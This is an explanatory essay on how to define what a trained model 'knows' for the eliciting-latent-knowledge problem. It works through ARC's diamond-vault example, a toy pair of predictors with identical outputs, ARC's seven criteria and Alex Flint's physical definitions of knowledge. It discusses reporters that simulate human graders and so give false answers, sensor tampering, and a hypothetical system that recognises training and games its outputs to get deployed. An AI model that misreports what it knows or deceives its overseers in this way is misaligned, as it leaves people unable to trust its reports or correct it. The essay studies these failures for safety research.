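# What a Trained Model Knows: Defining Latent Knowledge for Elicitation

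## The problem, and what a definition of a model's knowledge is for

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI model to report what it knows, including things that its ordinary outputs do not state. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and introduced its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report published through the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. They wanted a training method that would work whatever form the model's internal reasoning took. They did not formally define "knows", and researchers still disagree about its meaning. Some think that work on elicitation can do without a definition, several have proposed one, and others argue that no principled definition exists.

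The systems in question are neural networks, which are large arrangements of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the unit's activation, which goes on to other units. For example, suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1 and a function that turns negative totals into zero. Its activation is 5 on the inputs 3 and 1, and 0 on the inputs 1 and 4. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the training data. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, but the network computes new activations each time.

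In everyday usage, a network's knowledge is in its weights. *What are Weights?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes the learned weights as representing the model's "knowledge", with the word in quotation marks. This works for a general fact, such as which city is the capital of France, but less well for a fact about one occasion, such as whether a thief has taken a particular diamond this evening, because the weights are the same either way.

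### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a vault full of sensors and actuators to protect a diamond, which the owners watch through a camera. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the lens, and the results look alike on camera. The designers therefore add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Training might produce a direct translator, a reporter that converts the predictor's internal state into human terms and so answers "no" when that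 state represents the diamond as gone. It might equally produce a human simulator, a reporter that works out what a person would conclude from the visible evidence and so answers "yes" in the same case.

The two reporters are easiest to understand in the simplified case that the report analyses, where the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which, and it lets one calculate how probable some values are given others. The predictor might have one variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. The human simulator takes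 only the opening video, the actions and the forecast video from the predictor's net, and infers from them what a human would. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning this mapping between the AI's model of the world and the human's. The terms "direct translator" and "human simulator" are still current. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which trains language models under several grades of oversight, uses them in much the same sense.

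The two reporters give different answers only when the forecast video is misleading. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares their answers in two cases where the video shows a diamond. If the diamond is really there, both reporters answer "yes". If it is gone, the human simulator still answers "yes" and the direct translator answers "no". Developers can train a reporter only on cases where people are confident of the answer. On those cases, the two reporters score the same when the people are right, but the human simulator scores better when they are wrong, because it reproduces their mistake.

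Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a version of this worry. Suppose the grader makes no mistakes during training but would make one in some situation that training leaves out. A training method that is indifferent among agents that perform optimally on the training cases may then produce one that simulates the grader. If the grader does make mistakes in training, and they follow a learnable pattern, then every agent that performs optimally simulates the grader. The first result shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is. It also doesn't cover methods that favour one sort of reporter on other grounds, for instance by examining what happens inside the network. Such methods look like the natural way around the problem, and they raise the question of what to look for.

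### Why elicitation needs an account of "knows"

Elicitation succeeds when the report matches what the model knows. In their formal statement of the problem, Christiano and colleagues require that the trained model not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer. Checking the report against the truth does not show whether elicitation succeeded. Suppose the diamond has been stolen and the reporter says it is still there. If the predictor knew of the theft, the reporter failed to pass this on and the method has failed, but if the predictor did not know, a perfect reporter would have done no better.

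A correct "no" is ambiguous too, because a reporter with enough computing power could deduce the theft from the predictor's inputs and report its own conclusion. The same doubt applies to probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a given fact off a network's activations.

Friedl and colleagues replace "knows" with something exact. In their framework, an agent has a subjective causal model of its environment, and an answer is honest if it is the value this model makes most probable given what the agent observes. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy and repeats one of their rare errors is honest in this sense, although his call is wrong. The definition is clear and supports theorems, but it takes the agent's causal model as given and assumes that this model has the same variables as the true one. They also note that philosophers have no universally accepted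 theory of knowledge. Someone with an actual network of a few billion parameters still has to determine which causal model the network has, which is most of the original question.

Christiano and colleagues reply that research can make a lot of progress by using informal criteria to judge clear cases, and they expect a formal definition to come only with the solution. But a developer who wants to certify that a method has worked on a system nobody understands will need a firmer standard than whether informed people agree about easy examples.

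### What a definition should do

A definition of a model's knowledge should apply to an arbitrary network. In the Bayes-net case, the diamond has its own labelled variable. Christiano and colleagues grant that a real model will be messier, with heuristics, correlations and different kinds of model for different situations, and training labels none of these. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) makes the related point that a network does not look rules up in a database, and that one that sorts cats from dogs may conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. A definition that presupposes labelled variables would therefore not cover the trained networks it is needed for.

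The definition should also exclude mere traces of a fact. Light from the vault very slightly changes a rock in the wall, so the rock carries some trace of the theft. A hard disk that stores the security footage carries much more. Few people would say that the rock or the disk knows where the diamond is. If traces were enough, any network with access to the camera feed would count as knowing everything that anyone could work out from the feed, and the word "knowledge" would no longer help a developer decide whether a model can use a fact.

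The definition has to include facts that no human can check, because elicitation exists to uncover those facts. People may be unable to check a fact even when they have the same data as the model. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams all its camera and laser range-finder data to an operator who cannot interpret the laser data. The drone may estimate distances much better than the operator can. A rule that counted something as a model's knowledge only if a person could confirm it would exclude this case.

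Christiano and colleagues care only about questions that already mean something to the human and that have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood what had happened. In one of their examples, an AI describes the world as constantly changing physical fields and has no notion of a chair. If somebody secretly replaces a chair with a copy at 7:05, it is still plainly wrong to say that the same chair has been there all along. A definition needs to handle cases like this one, but it can postpone concepts that have no human counterpart.

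Finally, the definition should be testable, which is in tension with the requirement about uncheckable facts. If nobody can find out whether the diamond is there, nobody can test a claim about the model's knowledge by checking the diamond, so the test has to examine the network instead. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu et al., 2026) gives a lower bound on how many trials it takes to establish a claim about how a system computes its outputs. For a given kind of experiment, it measures the distance between the system and the nearest system for which the claim would be false, in terms of how much information each trial gives for telling the two apart. If the distance is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. If it is positive, the average number of trials needed to establish the claim with error probability α is at least log(1/α) divided by the distance. So a definition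 of knowledge is testable only if a model that knows the diamond is gone differs from one that does not know in a way that a feasible experiment can detect.

### Two predictors with the same outputs

An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows how hard it is to meet these requirements together. A vault has two actuators, and the bits a1 and a2 record whether each one fires (1) or not (0). The bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The diamond stays in place (D = 1) if exactly one actuator fires. If both fire, they tamper with the camera (T = 1). The camera shows a diamond (C = 1) if D = 1 or T = 1.

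Two predictors receive a1 and a2 and forecast C. Predictor A computes D and T, then computes C as "D or T". Predictor B computes C directly as "a1 or a2", without computing D or T.

| a1 | a2 | D (diamond stays) | T (tampering) | C (camera shows diamond) | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
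| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns agree in every row because "exactly one or both" is the same condition as "at least one". Both predictors forecast the camera perfectly, and since the table covers every possible input, no input can tell them apart by their outputs.

Pairs like this also occur outside invented examples. He and colleagues built a network of four noisy units that feed back into one another, and a simple one-way chain with exactly the same input–output behaviour at a chosen delay. Experiments restricted to inputs and outputs at that delay could never tell the two apart, but recording a single interior unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. They also examined 30 recurrent networks trained on one task, all 100% accurate. In ten, two hidden units were enough to carry the variable the task depends on; nineteen needed three, and one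 needed four.

Looking inside a network does not always yield one answer, though. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports on a small network trained to compute "exactly one of two", the function that determines D in the vault. Many different parts of the network reproduced the function perfectly, and each part had several valid but incompatible explanations of what it computed. He and colleagues could distinguish their networks because they had decided beforehand which quantity to measure. A definition of knowledge is meant to specify that quantity when we measure what a model knows.

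In the remaining row, both bits are 1, and the camera shows a diamond although the diamond is gone. A person who sees only the picture should put the chance that the diamond is gone at one in three, since three rows show a diamond and it is missing in one of them. A human simulator would answer that the diamond is there. Predictor A has computed D = 0 and T = 1, which a direct translator could translate. Predictor B has only its two input bits and an output of 1, which is also its output in the two rows where the diamond is safe. Anyone who has the bits and knows how the vault works can deduce the theft in one step, but B never takes that step.

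Christiano and colleagues offer an intuition that would credit B with the knowledge anyway. They argue that a predictor that did not "know" about the tampering could not have correctly forecast what the camera would show afterwards. But B forecasts it correctly by a shortcut that skips the tampering. The shortcut may exist only because the vault is so simple, and a predictor of a real building, with thousands of interacting parts, may be unable to predict the right picture without taking the theft into account. That is a conjecture about large networks, however, and it does not settle whether B knows about the tampering.

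When both bits are 1, a reporter attached to B that answers "yes, the diamond is there" gives a false answer. This is a failure of elicitation only if B knows that the diamond is gone.

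## Working from clear cases without a definition

Christiano and colleagues deliberately set aside the dispute over predictor B because they judge proposals only on clear cases, where informed people already agree that the model knows the answer.

### What a solution has to do

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (ELK) begins with an ordinary model trained to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs miss their target. A solution to ELK modifies the model and its training procedure so that the model can also answer a question in natural language after producing its usual outputs. The modified model must take a similar amount of computation to train, run about as fast as the original, and reach a similar loss. These conditions rule out honest systems that are too slow or too weak to use. The remaining condition is that the model must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows"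 is worse than another answer.

This condition is lenient because it allows ignorance, as well as questionable answers in cases where people would disagree about what the model knows.

Christiano and colleagues test proposals through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a situation in which it would produce a dishonest model. To win, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that the model knows the answer is wrong. If the case is murky, the breaker does not win.

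In one round, the builder proposes to penalise a reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes the theft before the final picture, so this seems to favour a reporter that bases its answer on the theft. The breaker then imagines a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has computed the rigging, a reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe. It can answer "safe" before the predictor has computed whether the robber goes through with the theft, so it relies on less of the computation than an honest reporter does. The breaker needs no theory of knowledge to show that the proposal fails.

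### The seven criteria

Suppose a model says "yes" when asked whether the diamond is in place, and the better answer is "no". Christiano and colleagues list seven features that together strongly suggest the model knew the better answer.

1. The question is about something definite in the world, and its meaning is plain both in this case and in the relevant training examples. This excludes questions whose meaning shifts between training and use.
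2. The two answers are very different. If they are estimates of a quantity, the gap between them is large compared with the uncertainty about the quantity and any vagueness in its definition. This excludes near misses.
3. The thing in question has observable effects, and people roughly understand them. This excludes hidden entities about which people could not say what would count as evidence.
4. The model understands how people use the words. It can predict what they would say about hypothetical cases, and it would answer correctly wherever people can judge for themselves, if doing so lowered its loss. This excludes mistakes of vocabulary.
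5. The fact matters to the model's task, in that the losses of different outputs would be very different if the fact had been different. This excludes idle details, such as the colour of the thief's gloves, which the model has no reason to keep track of.
6. Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and the model achieves a lower loss because of this correlation. This excludes a model that contains no trace of the fact, and also one that contains a trace but gains nothing from it.
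7. The same feature earns the low loss on this particular input. The model's output scores much better in the real world, where "no" is right, than it would in some counterfactual world where "yes" is the better answer. This excludes a model that usually tracks the fact but has lost track of it this time.

They don't claim that a model must have all of these features to know something, and they don't know how to test for them in an arbitrary case. They allow that a case might have all seven and people might still think the model didn't really know. The builder may then argue the point, and people judge whether the model knew.

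### The criteria applied to the two predictors

Both actuators fire and the camera shows a diamond, but the diamond is gone. Four of the criteria concern the question and the vault rather than the network, so A and B must get the same result on them. Both pass because the diamond is either in place or not, "yes" is far from "no", people know that a diamond in its place shows up on camera, and the right forecast across the four rows depends on where the diamond is. Neither tiny network understands language, so suppose that each one is part of a larger model that does.

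The criteria about the computation are easiest to apply to a slightly different question, whether anyone has tampered with the camera. Predictor A satisfies every criterion for this question. It computes T, which matches the tampering in all four rows. If T were forced to 0, A would wrongly forecast an empty pedestal when both actuators fire, so T's correlation with tampering lowers A's loss. The correlation also lowers the loss on this particular input, since A forecasts a diamond only because T is 1, and the camera would have shown an empty pedestal if the tampering had failed.

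Suppose that B is a single unit with weights 1 and 1, which outputs 1 whenever its total is at least 1. Over the four rows, the total is 0, 1, 1 and 2, so a total of 2 is a perfect sign of tampering. The unit outputs 1 for totals of both 1 and 2, so B would forecast just as well if every 2 became a 1. This sign of tampering therefore does nothing to lower B's loss, and B fails on this reading.

The total, taken as a number, has a correlation of about 0.82 with tampering, and B cannot forecast anything without it. So one could also argue that the total is a feature robustly correlated with tampering and responsible for the low loss. The criteria do not settle whether it is, because they do not specify what counts as a feature or how strong a robust correlation must be.

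Even predictor A fails the last criterion on the original question, whether the diamond is in place. A has computed D = 0, but it forecasts that the camera will show a diamond, which is also what the camera would have shown if the diamond had been in place. Its output therefore scores the same in the real and counterfactual worlds. This will happen whenever the faked picture is exactly what a safe diamond would have produced. An imperfect fake, such as a screen that later rips on camera, would restore the difference in loss.

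Christiano and colleagues can fairly reply that they never called the criteria necessary, and that most people would say A knows the diamond is gone. But then the conclusion that A knows this rests on people's judgment rather than on the criteria.

### Narrow elicitation and its border cases

Christiano and colleagues limit elicitation to questions with an unambiguous answer, and call this "narrow" elicitation. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one has clearly committed an undetected robbery. If someone replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years, it is much less clear how a reporter should answer.

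To decide what a method has to get right, they ask why a scene looks the way it does. Someone watching a video of healthy-looking people assumes that the AI kept them safe, they went on with their lives, and a working camera recorded it. Other histories would produce the same video. The people might be actors trained to look happy, or tiny computers might control some of their neurons. In such histories, the scene looks normal only because somebody did extra work to make it look that way. A good method has to distinguish the ordinary history from these alternatives, but it doesn't have to describe the alternative. If the truth is beyond human understanding, "it happened by chance" is an acceptable answer, because people still learn from it that the ordinary history is false.

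This approach lets Christiano and colleagues avoid several old puzzles. One is the ship of Theseus, which asks whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have gradually replaced every part. A model can report that the ship looks the same because people chose similar parts when they repaired it, without settling that question. The same goes for the secretly replaced chair, even if somebody replaces it piece by piece and it becomes debatable whether it is still the same chair.

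Suppose an AI makes a strawberry on a plate from scratch. It is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so nobody should expect a definite answer to "Is that really a strawberry?" But one can still ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The manufactured one has no such history, so a model's answer that it does would be unambiguously wrong.

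In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the human overseers mistakenly think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI's model contains viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, and the overseers can explain this sort of pattern only by miasma, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real lies behind the pattern. If a poisoner targeted the guests, the AI should say that miasma was not to blame. But Christiano and colleagues would not accept either case as a counterexample to a method, because the human theory is too poor for statements about miasma to be unambiguous.

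In one revealing case, a man named Bob has tiny robots in his neurons. When asked for a random number from 1 to 10, he says 7 because the robots made him say it. Christiano and colleagues accept "randomness" as the explanation, since people have no better model of such a choice. In another case, Bob is asked for the capital of France and says "Paris" because a machine has replaced the part of his brain that used to recall it. People do have a model of how someone recalls a fact, so the explanation "because he learned it in school" is plainly false.

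As the number example shows, a method could pass every narrow test while robots steered all the choices that the overseers consider random. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this and treat subtle manipulation as a separate problem. They think narrow elicitation may still be enough for safety, because people who are safe can take their time over the harder questions. They argue that if it has become unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. This is convincing for physical safety but less so for people's opinions, because a person could look perfectly healthy after years of having their small decisions nudged.

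### How long a definition can wait

A definition of knowledge would help little as long as every proposal fails on simple questions. The human simulator gives false answers about whether a diamond is in a room, and any sensible account of knowledge would count that as a failure when the predictor has a variable for the theft. Similarly, in philosophy, people often recognise a counterexample to a definition of knowledge without being able to offer a better definition.

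The method has also worked on a fairly large scale. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for proposals on how to get models to answer "straightforward" questions, meaning questions with an unambiguous right answer that the model knows. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The judges evaluated the proposals without a formal definition. Since ARC both set the problem and judged the entries, the contest is weaker evidence that independent judges would agree.

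However, the clear cases are clear largely because the breaker invents the predictor. The breaker can stipulate that the predictor has a variable for the theft, and can do the same for predictors A and B, but nobody can stipulate what is inside a trained network. Christiano and colleagues admit that even in the Bayes-net case they cannot say precisely what the functions that translate the predictor's variables into human ones should do, or why to expect such functions to exist. They reply that they only need counterexamples in which the right translation is obvious, and they work one out in detail for the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation. This is a good defence of using the method to refute proposals, but it doesn't show that the method can be used to approve one.

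A proposal that passes every clear case anyone can think of may have solved the problem, or it may still fail in cases where people cannot recognise the failure. Clear cases cannot distinguish these possibilities. Christiano and colleagues answer that by the time people seriously argue over whether a model "really knew", the field will have made a lot of progress, and the method might already be good enough to use. Both claims are plausible and justify postponing the definition, but a developer would still not know whether a method that passes every clear case is safe to rely on.

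Arguments that elicitation is impossible need a definition much sooner. Christiano noted, in a discussion of how much computation honest reporting might require, that such arguments often rest on murky cases, where it is unclear whether the model knows anything. Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem in their impossibility results by first formally defining an honest answer. Anyone who wants to show that a method always works would also need to start with a formal definition.

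It is harder to say whether people can judge the knowledge of a predictor far more capable than they are. They don't have to follow everything the predictor does. Christiano and colleagues point out that a person can understand "the diamond is not in the room" without understanding the robbery. But the person also has to decide whether the predictor understood that the diamond was gone, and predictor B shows that a correct forecast is not enough evidence of this.

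Looking inside the network may not help the judge much. When a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals, Christiano and colleagues warn that a reporter can easily "make up" the structure that human evaluators are looking for. To choose between rival interpretations, they suggest checking for consistency and for signs that the concept comes from the interpretation rather than the network. They say that fully defining those checks would be a plausible solution to ELK.

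Christiano and colleagues hold themselves to a stricter standard elsewhere in the same work. They imagine that aliens give humanity the code of a simulation that contains us. Once people found the right match between the code and everyday objects, it might "click into place". They decline to rely on this and want to describe how people would recognise the right match for any model of the world. It would be reasonable to ask for the same account of how people recognise knowledge, although Christiano and colleagues need the account of matching for a finished solution and use people's recognition of knowledge only to guide research.

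The seven criteria do not yet supply a definition. Christiano, replying to the researcher Abram Demski, compressed them into a single condition, that a model knows the value of X only when it behaves differently depending on X in order to obtain a lower loss. But he also said that the condition was not well defined, and that this was the main way in which ELK itself was not well defined. The vault case shows where the gaps are. Under his condition, predictor A cannot easily count as knowing that the diamond is gone, since its forecast would be the same if the diamond were safe. Whether B counts as knowing this depends on which numbers inside the unit count as a feature. Anyone who filled these gaps in one fixed way would have a definition, but would then have to defend its results even when they conflicted with people's judgment.

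### What ARC did next

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Christiano, 2022) describes a change of plan that grew out of the appendix on narrow elicitation. ARC planned to find the normal reason why the diamond appears on camera during training, then check whether the same reason applies to a new case. ARC did not yet have a solution, but Christiano wrote that it had "given up on the easy outs" and was trying to define formally what it means for something to happen for the typical reason. The question of why things look normal had been an informal guide to counterexamples, and it became the core of the proposed solution. Christiano conceded that ARC still lacked an adequate notion of explanation.

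The commenter Vaniver objected that many important tasks require unusual reasons. If an AI invents a cure for a previously incurable cancer, there is no normal reason for the cure to work. Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but could stay healthy for an unusual one. He was less sure about his strategy for handling such cases than about working on the simpler problem first.

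Ramana Kumar objected that the plan was unfalsifiable and had merely defined knowledge in a convenient way. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe in a case where the usual explanation for a safe-looking diamond still applies, and Kumar thought these two conditions contradicted each other. Christiano disagreed, arguing that researchers could look for cases in which people judge, before any definition, that a model knows the difference between two mechanisms, and then check whether the formal method misses it. He added that "know" was only an intuitive intermediate step, which researchers could skip if it caused trouble, because the goal is to detect elaborate plans to tamper with sensors. On this view, clear cases remain useful after a definition arrives, because researchers test the definition against them.

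ARC has kept the overall approach. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (Hilton, 2024) names eliciting latent knowledge as one of the two central subproblems that most of ARC's work addresses. It also describes the builder–breaker game as ARC's continuing method, with worst-case assumptions wherever success would depend on unknown facts about future systems. ARC's more recent description of its work gives formal mechanistic explanations of neural networks as the aim, and still refers readers to the 2021 report for the wider agenda.

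## Knowledge as a physical property of an artifact

Christiano and colleagues rely on people to judge what a model knows. In *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), a series of six online posts, the independent researcher Alex Flint looks for a definition that doesn't need a human judge. He asks what it means, at the level of physics, for knowledge to accumulate in one part of a closed system. The part could be a brain, a sheet of paper or a computer chip. He tries four definitions and rejects them all.

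In the opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), Flint explains why he wants a definition of knowledge. He suspects that anything that gains power over its environment must first gain knowledge of it. Developers who produce AI systems by large-scale search have little idea how the systems work inside, so a system may know more than anyone expected. One of his examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that builds up a detailed picture of how the people in the house behave. A more worrying system might work out that it is in training and choose its outputs so that its developers deploy it. Asking such a system what it knows would not help, because it might lie, so Flint wants a definition that applies directly to its internals.

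Flint pictures a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers in it, and someone who claims that knowledge is accumulating in one region of it. The definition should settle whether this claim is true, even if nobody has said which parts of the container are agents or computers. It should also cover anything that exerts goal-directed influence over the future. Flint did not ask for a practical way to detect knowledge, so a definition could meet his requirements and still not help a developer with a real network.

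### Resemblance between map and territory

Under the simplest of the four definitions, knowledge accumulates in a region as the region increasingly resembles the system around it. When a sailing ship's crew draws the nearby coastline, for example, the paper comes to resemble the coast. Flint makes "resemble" more exact by comparing the brightness of each point on a map with the brightness of the corresponding point on the ground. The map resembles the territory if knowing one brightness helps to predict the other. Someone could likewise compare the positions of figurines on a military planning table with the positions of real buildings.

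A map of a coast stored as a computer file is a counterexample to defining knowledge as resemblance. The state of the memory still depends on the shape of the coast, but nobody could see this by comparing the two. Flint concludes that no kind of resemblance based on a single state of the system can give both necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge. The definition also fails for neural networks, since nothing in predictor A's activations looks like a diamond on a pedestal.

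### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much one can learn about one thing by examining another. It builds on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because one yes-or-no question settles how it landed, and two fair coins have 2 bits. In general, the entropy H(X) is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the possible values of X, where p is the probability of each value. The mutual information between X and Y is

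I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two taken together. It is zero if X and Y are independent, and it equals H(Y) if X settles Y completely.

In the vault example, the diamond stays in place (D = 1) in two of the four equally likely rows, so H(D) is 1 bit. The table shows how much information different parts of the two predictors carry about D.

| Part examined | Its entropy | Its entropy together with D | Mutual information with D |
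|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs (a1, a2), in A or B | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| D and T, in A | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| The total inside B's single unit | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| The output C, in A or B | 0.81 bits | 1.5 bits | 0.31 bits |

The output carries less information because a picture of a diamond is compatible with the diamond being there or gone. The 0.31 bits is an average over both possible forecasts. A forecast of an empty pedestal removes all uncertainty about the diamond. In the more important case, where the forecast shows a diamond, the uncertainty falls only from 1 bit to about 0.92 bits.

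If knowledge is just mutual information, A and B both have complete knowledge of whether the diamond is in place, because A computes D and B's total is 1 exactly when the diamond is there. The wires that deliver a1 and a2 would count as knowing just as much, even before either predictor had computed anything.

The argument for this definition is that it avoids the problem of representation. Flint imagines a computer in the shipping container that uses a camera to find an object and records the object's position. An experimenter could run the scene many times with the object in different places and note the computer's physical state each time. The mutual information between the computer and its surroundings would rise once the computer had found the object, however it stored the position. The experimenter would not need to know that it was a computer. The experimenter would need many runs,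 because mutual information depends on probabilities and cannot be calculated from a single snapshot.

However, the light that reaches the camera also reaches the computer's casing. Each photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond there, so over time the casing accumulates a lot of information about the object's position. The casing would then count as knowing where the object is, just as the computer does. Flint also gives the more extreme example of a rock orbiting the Earth. Photons that bounce off the Earth leave subatomic traces on the rock's surface, giving it an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs.

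Another counterexample concerns self-knowledge and is easier to answer. A computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor is surely learning about itself. But the mutual information between any object and itself is its entropy, so it does not increase as the drawing proceeds, and a rock is also a "perfect map of itself". A commenter suggested asking instead whether part of the computer gains information about the whole. Over many runs with different processors, the mutual information between the processor and the memory that holds the diagram would increase as the computer draws.

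### Replies on behalf of mutual information

The commenter duck_master argued that mutual information is basically the right definition of knowledge and that Flint's counterexamples are real cases of it. Someone who examined the rock's quantum state for long enough could find out about human affairs. If they could examine it only as an ordinary solid object, they would learn roughly what it was made of and where its largest cracks were, but nothing about people. So what the rock knows depends on the level of detail used to describe it.

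This view is consistent, but it counts mere traces as knowledge, so it doesn't help with elicitation. It also requires us to choose a level of detail, and in predictor B the answer depends on that choice. B's unit carries 1 bit about the diamond if we describe it by its exact total, but 0.31 bits if we describe it only as on or off.

Flint replied that he wanted to know what an AI could act on. He would be far more concerned about a robot vacuum with a sophisticated understanding of human psychology than about one that had only recorded videos of people, even if the videos contained all the data needed for that understanding. duck_master suggested that an object knows a fact if it contains a fairly simple representation of it, and that the knowledge is actionable if the representation is simple enough for an agent to base actions on. A computer that stored only cryptographic hashes of its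 observations (scrambled codes that nobody can feasibly reverse) would have knowledge that nobody could act on. Flint doubted that simplicity was enough. Notches in wood that record the moon's path over many nights are very simple, but they are less useful for action than a textbook on Newtonian mechanics, even one stored as a complicated computer file.

Another reply is to require robustness. Jemist, commenting on the resemblance post, noted that a rock on the moon would not have the same mutual information with human history if someone moved it a couple of atoms to the left, but a ship moved by the same amount would still produce the same map of the coast. This separates maps from rocks quite well, and it also excludes the casing. Jemist admitted that it does not fit everything, since a person can know the position of a single atom. A bigger weakness is that it does not exclude the hard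 disk full of security footage, because engineers design hard disks to survive small disturbances. It also fails to separate A from B, because a small disturbance would not make the possible totals inside B's unit hard to tell apart.

Someone else doubted whether the casing carries much information. Light from many other things also strikes it, and an observer who knows nothing about that light may be unable to interpret the marks. In the extreme case, encrypting a message with a perfectly random key produces text that carries no information about the message for anyone without the key. Ordinary noise rarely hides information so completely. A mark that matches a particular bit 60% of the time carries only about 0.03 bits about it, but 300 such marks with independent errors together carry almost the whole bit. Flint's counterexample therefore still holds unless the noise affects all the marks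 in a coordinated way.

Chloe Thompson tried a measure that does not need probabilities. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. She proposed that a region r contains knowledge about x to the extent that having r shortens the program needed to produce x. This works for a single object, such as an inscribed rock from outer space, even if we don't know how the inscription got there. But Thompson soon noticed that the measure does not account for how long the program takes to run, so it does not capture how hard the information is to use. She also found that its average value is close to ordinary mutual information. She wanted something closer to a measure of what a decoder with limited resources can extract.

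One commenter accepted mutual information as the most basic kind of knowledge and proposed building more complicated kinds from it. Under this proposal, information is accessible relative to a goal if it makes an object better at achieving that goal. Flint liked the simplicity but asked how to define a goal. His objection is fair, since he wanted a definition that did not assume agents.

### Digital abstraction layers

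Flint next tried to exclude the rock by ignoring irrelevant physical detail. Many arrangements of electrons in a computer's memory cell count as "high", and many others count as "low". If we know which cells are high and which are low, we can predict the next pattern of highs and lows without knowing where any particular electron is. Flint calls such a grouping a digital abstraction layer. The detailed arrangements are the low-level configurations, and the groups are the high-level ones.

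DNA has a similar layer, in which each position holds one of four bases and so carries up to 2 bits, whatever the exact positions of the atoms. Flint gives an example from the Game of Life, in which enthusiasts have built a huge pattern that itself runs the game, with thousands of small cells acting together as one large cell. The large cells obey the same rules, so their current state is enough to predict their next state. Most groupings do not have this property. For example, knowing whether each row contains an odd or even number of live cells is not enough to predict whether those numbers will be odd or even at the next step.

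Under the resulting definition, knowledge accumulates in a region when the high-level configurations of its digital layer gain mutual information with the low-level configurations of the whole system. This covers computers, genomes and, according to Flint, the connection strengths in a brain. It excludes traces left by stray photons in a rock or casing. It also covers self-knowledge, because a computer that draws a diagram of its own circuits gains high-level information about its low-level structure.

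Flint's counterexample is a computer that records every image from its camera. It has at least as much mutual information with its surroundings as a computer that uses the same images to build a model and then discards them. If knowledge were mutual information, a recorder could know more than a human who forgets most observations but can build models and act on them. Flint attributes the problem to the fact that a computer can never increase its mutual information with the outside world by processing data without new observations, so turning raw footage into an understanding of human psychology could never count as gaining knowledge.

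This counterexample is particularly damaging for work on trained models because the activations of a network running on a digital chip already belong to a digital abstraction layer. The definition therefore excludes hardly anything inside the network and still treats A and B as equal.

### Precipitation of action

The recorder seems to lack knowledge because it does nothing with its recordings. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) therefore considers defining knowledge by its effect on what an entity does. In one example, a computer searches the sky for a satellite and has only enough power to send it one message. At the start, the computer has a reasonable chance of success wherever the satellite is. As it observes more and settles on an estimate, it becomes very likely to succeed if the satellite is where it expects and very likely to fail otherwise. On this view,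 accumulating knowledge means committing to particular ways the world could be.

The same holds for knowledge that seems to make people more flexible. Flint imagines growing up in a community without technology and then learning to use a search engine. This would help him in many situations, but it would also make him depend on search engines being accurate.

He turns the idea into a test with two computer-driven go-karts. One uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next bend and plans its turn. The other drives straight until it hits a wall, then corrects its course slightly. Suppose somebody freezes the world as each kart enters a right-hand bend and replaces the bend with a left-hand one. The planning kart now does worse than if it had approached a left-hand bend normally. The swap doesn't affect the other kart's performance, because it never made any prediction about the bend. The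 general test is to "kidnap" an agent into many similar environments and compare its performance with how it would have done if it had been there from the start. The more systematically the kidnapping harms its performance, the more it knew about the original environment.

If the simple kart stores all its sensor data on a hard drive but still steers by hitting walls, it does not have the planning kart's knowledge of the bend, because kidnapping makes no difference to it.

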